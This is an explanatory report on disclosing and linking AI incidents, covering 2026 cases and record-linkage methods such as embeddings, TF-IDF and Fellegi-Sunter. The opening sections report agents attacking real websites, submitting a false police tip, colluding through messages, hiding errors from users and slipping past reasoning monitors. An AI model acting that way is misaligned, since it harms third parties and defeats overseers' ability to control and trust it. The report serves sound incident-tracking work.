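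Searches can also fail when they rely on a model's own explanation of its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that its actions had no real consequences.

Outsiders learn what a company's search found only if the company publishes it. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September. Many may be trivial or duplicates, but outsiders cannot check how the companies chose the few they published.

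### How long the incidents took to surface

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, the model used the tip form to say it might have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

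Anthropic told the police that it had discovered on 28 September that Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia crime website, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The company notified the police on 7 October and disclosed the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside others in which Claude had worked around restrictions on websites. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They had held the tip since July, but it was marked as spam in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Claude had left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had little reason to connect the tip with an AI company.

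Anthropic's first search could not have found this case because it covered only cybersecurity tests. The larger search went beyond them, but Anthropic reported its results only for incidents at least as serious as the original four. That was a sensible priority in an emergency, but it leaves out the milder events that anyone looking for precursors would want.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised that month for what Geo News describes as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

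| Incident | Happened | Found | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three Claude incidents in Irregular's tests | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months to find; 6 days to publish |
| Fourth Claude incident in Irregular's tests | January | August | 9 September | 6–8 months to find; up to 6 weeks to publish |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | By 29 July | By 29 July | 4 August | At least 6 days to publish |
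| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Up to 3 days to find; 7 days to publish |
| Two of OpenAI's September cases | May | By September | 16 September | About 4 months in all |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | September | 2–4 months in all |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days to find; 11 days to publish |

For the Claude incidents, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. AISI detected its incident much faster because its security staff were monitoring traffic at the time. The long delays are partly a result of searching old logs, which turns up old incidents, and such delays may not be typical of AI failures in general.

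On 16 September, OpenAI tried to make its disclosures more regular by publishing six cases and a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern, so precursors can be included. Martin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that automated systems in two of the six cases improvised ways to communicate with each other, as OpenAI's agents had done before the Hugging Face breach. In another case, a model wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. But an industry analyst told CBS News, for *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, that the process is still internal and voluntary.

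OpenAI disclosed four more cases on 16 October, bringing its published total to 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the four as critical, yet took months to discover and disclose them.

### Which incidents are connected

OpenAI said that the incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach, and the published details support this. Agents at OpenAI exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake and AISI had provided it on purpose. Patching the flaw at OpenAI would not have prevented the other two incidents. Mondaq's legal commentary *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that conflating these events will lead to the wrong remedy.

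The incidents in Irregular's tests share a cause, but Irregular goes further and says that the later public disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's of 30 July and "are not materially separate incidents". This confuses a shared cause with a single event. By Irregular's own account, different models attacked the same real domain during tests for several customers. Irregular traces the issue to one evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and they affected three different organisations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). A single merged entry would show that the connection was open but not how often models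 had used it to attack someone.

The open connection also doesn't explain why the models attacked real systems once they were online. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had mostly described the real systems as part of a simulation. It revised that view in September after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anyone who had classified the incidents by cause from the July post would have needed to review that classification.

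The same model, Mythos 5, tried to spread malicious code through public software channels in both Anthropic's incident and AISI's, which makes a shared cause more plausible, although the controls on internet access were different. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. AISI's results seem to fit this pattern, with 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs of Mythos 5 and two in 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the 17 came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are much weaker evidence about the model than 17 independent cases would be.

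In AISI's tests, some agents' actions also influenced agents running other companies' models. One agent left an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, in a public place, and GPT-5.6 Sol found and used it. Another posted public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions. OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly on their message boards, but there is no known connection between the two groups.

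### Incidents that outsiders found

People outside the companies can find incidents by studying traces that agents leave on public websites. Nolan (2026) reported one such finding on 9 September in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Transluce, a research organisation, publishes examples of agent activity on the open internet in *Incident Investigations*, and sometimes cannot tell whose agents they were. One entry from October describes possible agents searching historical newspapers, but the model and operator are unknown. Outside investigators can spot activity that a company has missed or not disclosed, but they can't see the task that prompted it.

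In October, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and impersonated staff. Three such events occurred during an outside alignment evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, and the agents accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Because Epoch AI named Trajectory Labs, readers can connect the events to a particular evaluation. Readers could not do this with Hugging Face's first disclosure. The Epoch AI events also occurred in an alignment test, so a search limited to cybersecurity tests, like Anthropic's in July, would have missed them.

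### METR's catalogue and its call for investigations

METR had begun collecting incidents from several developers before the Hugging Face breach. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. METR compiled the list for its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of AI agents inside leading companies that covered February and March 2026.

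Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, with 21 in Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) and three in an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half the catalogue therefore depends on Anthropic's willingness to describe its models' faults, so readers can't use the numbers to tell which developer's agents misbehave most.

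METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR found no agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so it concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. It may have found none partly because an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to end up in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

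Some earlier published cases resemble the summer's incidents. Thirteen of METR's entries come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later cited that model's use of low-level system access to search for credentials as an earlier, milder form of recklessness. But Anthropic's pre-release testing had not shown that its models could behave this badly. The company knew about the tendency but not how far a model would take it, because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

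On 28 July, METR published a proposal for independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track misaligned behaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar events. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. This could test whether the events of May and June made OpenAI's research model more likely to attack Hugging Face, which OpenAI's published evidence doesn't settle.

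Anthropic has since given METR much of this access. Their agreement initially lasts eight weeks, compared with the six days the outside investigators had at OpenAI's offices. It covers confidential conversations with staff and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. METR would then have seen internal records from all three organisations. If its agreements allow it to compare them, it could check for shared causes that outsiders can only infer from published summaries.

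## How the AI Incident Database matches new reports to known incidents

Most people who want to link AI failures have to start from published reports like those in AIID, because they will never see the internal records that Anthropic has opened to METR. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. AIID's editors added 148 more incidents between May and July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Each time a report arrives, someone has to work out whether AIID already covers the event. Researchers have tried to automate this step, and their results show roughly which links software can find by comparing texts.

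### The editors' workflow

The editors follow a guide that Atherton and McGregor revised in October 2026. They first enter the new document as a report, with its own title, author, date and full text. Then they either attach the report to an existing incident or write a new incident entry. A new entry has a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the AI system, its developer, its deployer and the people or things it harmed.

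Before writing a new entry, an editor searches the database for the companies, products, places and court cases in the report, along with alternate spellings and distinctive phrases. If the event is already there, the editor adds the report to the existing entry, even when it includes new victims, corrected figures or a later lawsuit. An editor who can't tell whether the event is already there should keep the report and ask for a review rather than guess.

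Editors can record a new event as a variant of an existing incident if the two closely match in system, causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants in 2022 to spare editors from researching every similar case from scratch. If facial recognition at a checkpoint kept misidentifying people, each later misidentification would get a number under the first incident. AIID:50.3, for example, would be the third variant of incident 50.

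The conditions for a variant are strict. If a report doesn't name the system, or the mechanisms differ, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer the looser "related incident" link. A shared brand name doesn't establish that two reports involve the same system, because a product sold under one name in 2022 may be a very different system by 2026.

The database's matching rules may leave two related crashes in Chicago unlinked. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly hit a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, also hit a bus shelter. Atherton lists the crashes as separate incidents, and they can't be variants because the two companies' robots are different systems. The title of the Coco entry doesn't give a cause, but if that robot also failed to detect the glass, both have a weakness that every operator of delivery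 robots would want to know about.

Editors sometimes search for earlier events. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo prompted Atherton to read local coverage and work backwards in time. The batch he published in August includes 15 Kosovo incidents dating back to August 2025. This is a manual precursor search, although it groups events by place and topic rather than by cause. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so they don't show that Kosovo has more incidents than other countries.

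The database records material without a qualifying event as an issue or leaves it out. By default, the guide excludes model errors that stay inside testing and have no real consequences. Even if someone outside OpenAI had known about the message board its agents started in May, the editors would probably have rejected a report of it under this rule. The rule keeps the collection manageable, but it excludes many of the events that came before the Hugging Face breach.

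### What the editors find hard to separate

Editors often can't tell where one incident ends and the next begins. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and described the cases they found hardest.

Some events have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and the harm went on for years as families fell into debt and lost children to foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

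Repeated failures cause a similar problem. News reports of crashes involving the same driver-assistance system often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another, so investigators group them. One AIID entry covers a US regulator's inquiry that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Sidhu and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

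Other harms are spread across so many people that no single victim stands out. For example, AIID has an entry on YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more election-fraud content to the users most sceptical of the result. Causes are often uncertain too. An editor has to ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and the logs that might show this are usually private and sometimes lost.

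Influence campaigns pose several of these difficulties at once because journalists tend to cover many separate posts and videos in one story. The current guide lets editors record both the campaign and a single event within it, and attach the same report to both. This is sensible, but some reports then have two correct matches, and others have a match that a reasonable editor would dispute. Software trained on AIID treats the editors' past decisions as correct, so its accuracy scores measure how often it agrees with the editors.

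### How embedding retrieval works

AIID has had software to suggest matches since 2022. In *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (2022), Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson describe a tool they built as students at Oregon State University. The tool turned roughly the first 2,000 words of a report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compared that embedding with one for each incident, which was the average of the embeddings of that incident's reports.

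When the students took a report out of the database and treated it as new, the tool found the right incident about 94% of the time. It gave odd results for texts of only a few sentences. It also seemed to score incidents with few reports too low, which matters for precursors because minor events attract little coverage.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested newer models on the same task. Their method has four steps:

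1. Join the title and description of the new report into one text, and do the same for every incident in the database. Strip out line breaks, emojis and very common words such as "the".
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a vector, which is another name for the list of numbers.
3. Calculate how similar the report's vector is to each incident's vector.
4. Rank the incidents from most to least similar, and show an editor the top of the list.

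The usual measure for the third step is cosine similarity:

cos(r, i) = (r · i) / (‖r‖ × ‖i‖)

Here r is the report's vector and i is an incident's. To get r · i, the software multiplies each number in r by the number in the same position in i and adds up the results. ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing r · i by both lengths gives a score between −1 and 1 that depends only on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

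Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the report's vector is (3, 4), incident A's is (4, 3) and incident B's is (4, −3). All three have a length of 5. The score for A is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96, and the score for B is (12 − 12) / 25, or 0. The software therefore ranks A first.

Two measures show how good such rankings are. Accuracy@K is the share of reports whose correct incident appears among the first K suggestions. Mean reciprocal rank also accounts for how high the correct incident appears, by scoring each report as 1 divided by the rank of its correct incident and averaging the scores. If the correct incidents for four reports come 1st, 2nd, 1st and 4th, the scores are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.25, and the mean reciprocal rank is 0.6875. Accuracy@3 for these reports is 0.75, because one correct incident falls outside the top three. When researchers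 cut the list off at three, that report scores zero and the mean reciprocal rank (now MRR@3) falls to 0.625.

### How well it worked

Russo and colleagues used a copy of AIID from October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports after they removed the issues. They trained their models on three quarters of the reports, tuned them on an eighth and tested them on the remaining eighth, 475 reports. They call the test reports "variants", but these are ordinary reports, not variants in AIID's sense.

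The methods compared include BM25, a long-established search formula that scores texts by the words they share. A second version adds phrases generated by a language model to make shared words more likely. Cross-encoders process the report and the incident together and produce a single score. In the table, a miss is a test report whose correct incident was not in the top three. The miss counts are approximate and are out of 475 reports.

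| Method | Accuracy@3 | MRR@3 | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.584 | 0.526 | 198 |
| BM25 with generated phrases | 0.704 | 0.637 | 141 |
| Better of two cross-encoders | 0.666 | 0.554 | 159 |
| Best embedding model | 0.982 | 0.963 | 9 |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 0.772 | 0.707 | 108 |

Judging by its two scores, the best embedding model ranked the correct incident first for about 95% of reports. Two other embedding models did almost as well, with Accuracy@3 of 0.974 and 0.980, so the choice among the three matters little.

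One of the paper's examples suggests why word matching did so badly. In one AIID incident, a warehouse robot burst a can of "bear spray" and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital. A local news report describes "bear repellent", an "automated machine" and 54 workers who needed treatment. A person can easily tell that these are the same event, but a program that counts shared words has much less evidence to link them.

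The comparison is a little unfair to BM25 because, unlike BM25, the embedding models were trained on AIID's own reports. But Russo and colleagues also trained the cross-encoders, which did far worse, so training alone can't explain the embedding models' advantage.

The models scored slightly higher on reports with descriptions shorter than the median (0.989) than on those with longer ones (0.973), so they don't seem to have the 2022 tool's problem with short texts. They scored much lower with titles alone, so an editor who has only a headline shouldn't rely on the ranking.

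Russo and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes as the training data grow. They sorted the training reports by date and added them in five batches of 571, training a separate model at each stage and testing it on the same set of reports. Accuracy@3 rose from 0.921 with one batch to 0.940 with two, fell to 0.883 with three, then rose to 0.953 and stayed there. They describe the improvement as consistent, but with three batches the correct incident was in the top three for about 27 fewer test reports than with two. They give no margins of error, so the dip may partly be chance.

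The final 0.953 is also lower than the 0.982 in the main test, even though the model had about as many training reports by then. Accuracy@10 was 0.975 at the start and the end. The extra data mainly improved the order of the suggestions, with MRR@3 rising from 0.859 to 0.926. The starting figure may be the most useful for someone building a new database, since 571 reports were enough to put the right incident in the top three more than nine times in ten.

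Only the training reports were in date order, so this experiment doesn't show how a model trained on old incidents would perform on new kinds of failure.

### What the test leaves out

An editor's job is harder than this test, in which every report belonged to an incident already on the list. In real use, the first report of any incident has nothing to match, but the software still returns a ranking. There were 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, so roughly a quarter of the reports had no match when they arrived. The software could treat a report as a new incident if no existing one scored above some cut-off, but Russo and colleagues did not test this.

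The test reports may also have been easier to match than new ones. AIID's editors write each incident description from the reports they have, so they had probably used some test reports to write the descriptions that the models were supposed to find. Other reports on the same incident were often in the training data, since incidents in the sample had almost five reports on average. A new report has neither advantage. Russo and colleagues say a trial in the editors' real workflow would be valuable.

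They also point out that their method compares one report with one incident at a time and ignores patterns across a group of reports. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, goes further. Its software finds a small pool of possible matches for each article, predicts whether each pair describes the same incident, and then conservatively groups the matching articles. Because each prediction is yes or no, an article can be left unmatched. *RiskNet* also extracts details such as the date, place, people involved and cause, which can help distinguish similar events.

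Those details matter because different events can look nearly identical in writing. AIID has separate entries for two sets of AI-generated airport videos about Kosovo's diaspora voters. The videos from November 2025 showed the voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti, and those from December showed them opposing him. The entries' titles differ by one word. A ranking would probably put each incident near the top for reports about the other, which helps an editor who reads both, but it would be risky to let software merge them automatically.

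Russo and colleagues worked within one database. A two-line bug ticket from a company's files would be harder to match than a news article. Records from databases with different editorial rules, which *Whose Risks Count?* had to combine, would also be harder to match.

The experiment's main limitation for finding precursors is that it tested only same-event links. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on similar text may overlook causal mechanisms that a report doesn't state explicitly. News reports usually cover victims, places and consequences in much more detail than causes, so two texts can be similar because the damage was similar. In the invented case of the customer-service agent, the hotel's ticket and the retailer's report would probably score high because both describe deleted customer records. The vendor's log describes a cancelled job with no deleted accounts, so it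 would probably score lower, even though the same fault caused all three incidents.

### Matching past incidents to present uses

Embeddings can also be used to compare past incidents with how organisations use AI now. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a system for this from Trustible, a company that has an AI governance platform and sponsors AIID. The system is meant to warn organisations about past failures before they repeat them.

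Kornilova and colleagues find relevant incidents by comparing intended uses. They argue that searching by product or vendor works badly because a popular model has incidents from many unrelated uses, most of them irrelevant to any one customer, while a very relevant incident may involve a different model.

Incident reports describe what went wrong but seldom what the system was for, so a language model writes a short statement of purpose for each incident, as if writing before the system went into use. It writes a similar statement for each use in an organisation's inventory of AI systems, leaving out details about data handling and controls. The software then turns the statements into embeddings and ranks them by similarity. This way, a company that uses a tool to suggest code to its programmers can find an incident in which a different coding tool produced unlicensed code.

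The system needs only the information an organisation is willing to put in its inventory, which helps when companies keep so much confidential. In the invented case, a public record of the hotel's incident in April could have reached the retailer before it lost its accounts in May, because both used an agent for customer service. But the retailer would also have received reports of every other customer-service failure on file, from wrong refunds to offensive replies, and the method would not have singled out the deletion as the one to worry about.

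It is also unclear how well the matching works, because Kornilova and colleagues publish no accuracy figures. They acknowledge that a language model may misstate a system's purpose. Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning, although AIID says the company did not pay for the post.

### Matching by cause

AIID records the causes of incidents using its Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which classifies what a system was for, how it worked and which technical fault made it fail. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. Users can then look for shared causes by searching for incidents with the same kind of failure.

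But the work is slow, and annotators had covered only 188 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024. The scheme also fits poorly when the technology works as intended and a person misuses it, as with most deepfakes. Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that AIID had not applied any of its taxonomies to the whole database. They also warn that categories based on technology go out of date, and that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme that predates modern language models.

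Language models can label causes much faster. Sidhu and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Simon Mylius used language models to suggest causes from incident reports. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) applies the idea to 253 incidents involving AI agents. Two models each read the same record with the same instructions and choose one of 11 root causes, including "untrusted instruction", "unchecked authority", "wrong target" and "goal overreach". A third model settles disagreements, which arose on 134 incidents. The models also labelled other features, such as the setting, so not all of those disagreements concerned the cause.

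Labels like these are useful for sorting, but they are too broad to establish a shared-cause link. Two agents may both have overreached without sharing a fault that an engineer could fix. Linking every pair of incidents with the same label would also produce nearly 2,800 links even if the 253 incidents were spread evenly over the 11 causes, and more if they were spread unevenly.

A single label also leaves out other causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends private data to an outsider after reading malicious instructions on a web page. The page and the agent's weak input filtering are both causes, and each needs a different fix. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the models choose the cause closest to the agent's decision when two would fit. For the Hugging Face breach, that rule would probably select the agents' overreach and leave out the shared server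 that gave them a way onto the internet.

The models may also get the cause wrong. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested language models on reports of failures in cloud computing services and found that they often invented plausible causes or repeated surface details. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented users from uploading files. The model correctly said that uploads had failed but blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". Automatic scoring can miss such errors because the wrong answer shares many words with the correct one. The models went wrong largely because the reports contained too little evidence. Cloud failures differ from AI incidents, but public reports of AI incidents have the same weakness.

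Having a second model check the first doesn't solve this, because if the report leaves out the cause, both may make the same reasonable guess and their agreement will look like confirmation. The older taxonomy's distinction between known and potential causes would help, especially if the models also had to quote the sentence that supports each label. In the Chicago crashes, an annotator could cite the report that the Serve robot failed to detect glass, but could mark the same failure only as a potential cause for the Coco robot, which would be enough to justify asking Coco for its logs.

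## Combining records from three public incident databases

AIID, AIAAIC and AIM each contain incidents that the others lack, but they also overlap, so combining them requires working out which entries describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* did this to compare AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors, which required a list with each incident appearing only once. Several choices that suit such a list make precursors harder to find.

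### From three databases to 9,001 incidents

The study took AIID's records as of 1 September 2026 and those of the other two databases as of 8 September. It grouped them in six steps:

1. Join records that cite the same news article or the same AIID incident number.
2. Have a language model screen the AIM events that no AIID or AIAAIC record covers, and drop those in which no harm occurred or AI played no part in the harm.
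3. Form clusters of records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries have a similarity score of at least 0.2.
4. Have the model divide each cluster into groups, one per incident.
5. Have the model judge certain remaining pairs of records or groups, and repeat the test whenever it answers "same".
6. Name each incident after its AIID or AIAAIC record, or after its earliest record if it has neither.

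The first step, matching records that cite the same article, takes little effort and uses strong evidence, since records of unrelated events seldom cite the same article. A shared article isn't proof of a link, because a round-up can cover several unrelated incidents.

The second step applies only to AIM, because human editors had already selected the entries in the other two databases. As a result, a near miss that AIID's editors accepted stays in the pool, while a similar one recorded only in AIM is removed.

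In the fourth step, the model joins records that describe the same occurrence, one continuous episode, or a response such as a lawsuit or a recall. It keeps records separate if they describe different occurrences of the same kind, or the same harm by different companies. When a match is uncertain, it also keeps the records separate, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

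The model can't merge two AIID or AIAAIC records at this stage. The fifth step tests such pairs one at a time if their similarity is at least 0.3, along with pairs of groups that the earlier clustering may have wrongly separated. A first answer of "different" is final. If the model first judges a pair to be the same incident, it judges the pair twice more without seeing its first answer, and the majority answer is used.

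Suppose, hypothetically, that with a single vote the model would merge 10% of unrelated pairs and miss 10% of genuine ones, and that its errors are independent from one vote to the next. Under the study's rule, it would merge only 1.9% of unrelated pairs and miss slightly more genuine ones, 10.9%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model that rereads the same two texts is likely to repeat its mistake.

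The combined dataset contains 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and AIM supplied the other 6,129. The study's classifications of incidents, such as by type of risk and who was harmed, agreed closely with a human coder's, but this comparison doesn't show how often the model grouped the records correctly.

### Narrowing 40 million pairs

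The simplest way to find duplicates would be to compare every record with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n records. For 9,001 records, that is about 40.5 million comparisons, and the study started with more records. At one second per pair, a language model would take about 469 days. If it wrongly joined one in every 1,000 unrelated pairs, it would also make about 40,000 false merges.

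The number of possible links grows so quickly with database size that most projects must first reduce the number of pairs they compare (Murray 2016, *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*). *Whose Risks Count?* does this with the date limit and the similarity score in its third step.

The score is based on TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". This gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a record, and less weight the more records it appears in. A common version of the formula is:

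weight = tf × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the record, N is the number of records, and df is the number of records that contain the word. With 10,000 records and base-10 logarithms, a word that appears once in a record has a weight of 1 if 1,000 records contain it, 2 if 100 do, and 3 if 10 do. Each record then becomes a list of word weights, and software compares two lists with the cosine formula also used for embeddings.

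Suppose one record reads "agent deleted loyalty accounts" and another "assistant deleted customer accounts". Let "loyalty" have a weight of 3, "deleted" 2 and every other word 1. The records share "deleted" and "accounts", so their similarity is (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√15 × √7), or about 0.49. This is well above the 0.2 threshold, so the pair would go forward if the dates were close enough.

A third record, "chatbot wiped guest profiles", may describe the same fault, but it shares no words with the other two and so scores 0 against both. The embedding models that Russo and colleagues tested are better suited to such rewording. TF-IDF is quick and needs no training, and a cut-off as low as 0.2 passes many loosely similar records to the language model for checking. But the language model can't check pairs that score below the cut-off. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019)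 lists these missed pairs among the method's limitations.

### How time windows split incidents

AIM has its own, much shorter window. Its software runs daily on events from the previous one to four days and adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD says articles that appear later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". The software can still catch these later, by comparing each new event's summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and using a language model to judge whether any belong together.

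AIM's four-day window limits which articles join an entry, while the 45-day window in *Whose Risks Count?* limits which finished entries the software compares. The longer window can therefore link some reports of the same incident that the shorter one puts in separate entries.

Matching summaries can't reunite all the articles that the four-day window separates. Mengesha and colleagues observe that articles about an incident often appear months or even years after it, and they think the window probably has a real effect on AIM's counts. In the case of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced its involvement only five days after Hugging Face's first disclosure, but articles about the announcement would still have missed a window that opened with the disclosure. AIM would have had to match the two sets of articles by their summaries, and the first set could not have mentioned OpenAI's role.

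AIID and AIAAIC also date incidents by when the event happened, while AIM uses the publication date of a news report. Where *Whose Risks Count?* could establish both when the harm began and the date on the record, the recorded date was later by a median of 117 days, and by at least 485 days in a quarter of cases. Two records of one incident can therefore easily be dated more than 45 days apart if one uses the date of the harm and the other the date of the news. Unless they cite the same article, they may remain listed as separate incidents.

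Late coverage matters even more for identifying an incident's causes. AIM's software writes an entry's summary when it adds the entry, using three articles from different outlets. A summary of the Hugging Face breach written in July could not have included anything from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The software would probably have put later articles about the causes in a new entry, or added them to an old one without changing its summary.

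### Weighing agreement field by field

A time window excludes two records 46 days apart just as firmly as two records five years apart. Probabilistic record linkage is more flexible because it lets strong agreement on one detail make up for disagreement on another. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave the method its mathematical basis. Its main examples were files about people, but the theory also covers records of events.

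The method compares two records one field at a time. For each field, an analyst estimates how often true matches would give the observed result and how often non-matches would. The ratio of the first estimate to the second is evidence for a match if it is above 1 and against a match if it is below 1.

Suppose two records of AI incidents name the same developer and model version and date the event to the same week, but describe different types of harm. With invented probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

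| Field | Result | Chance in true matches | Chance in non-matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| Model version | Agrees | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 |
| Week | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Harm type | Disagrees | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 2,565, which means these results are 2,565 times as likely for matching records as for non-matching ones. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes the resulting decision rule as a likelihood ratio test.

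To turn this into a probability, the analyst also needs the odds of a match before looking at the fields. If there is one matching pair for every 10,000 non-matching pairs, the odds after the comparison are 2,565 / 10,000, or about 0.26. The probability of a match is 0.26 / 1.26, or about 20%. Even though the two records agree on three of four fields, they probably describe different events, because non-matching pairs are so much more common than matching ones.

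If the harm types had been the same, the last ratio would have been 0.70 / 0.20, or 3.5, and the probability about 71%. A single field can therefore change whether two records are linked, and a precursor and the later disaster are likely to differ in type of harm.

Fellegi and Sunter allowed three decisions for each pair of records: link, non-link and possible link. The analyst chooses acceptable rates of false merges and missed links, which set two thresholds for the product of the ratios. Pairs above the upper threshold become links, and pairs below the lower one become non-links. The pairs in between are possible links, which a person examines. Because manual review is expensive, the best rule sends the fewest pairs to review at the chosen error rates.

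As with the credentials in the Hugging Face breach, their method gives more weight to agreement on a rare name than on a common one. Because OpenAI appears in hundreds of incidents, two records that both name it are weaker evidence of a match than two that name the same obscure vendor. If one record names no developer, that field doesn't count for or against a match.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent among matching records and among non-matching records. In Fellegi and Sunter's example, errors in people's names must be unrelated to errors in their addresses, and two different people who share a name must be no more likely to share an address than two who don't.

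The example above breaks this rule. A model version belongs to one developer, so records that agree on version must also agree on developer, and using both fields counts some of the evidence twice. Treating developer and version as a single field gives a ratio of 40 instead of 380 (9.5 × 40). The odds of a match fall to 0.027, and the probability drops from 20% to under 3%.

Fellegi and Sunter's theory of record linkage allows related details to be grouped. They also believed the method would tolerate some dependence between fields if the files contained enough identifying information. However, *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* finds that the method's promise has been hard to achieve because it needs a very good statistical model.

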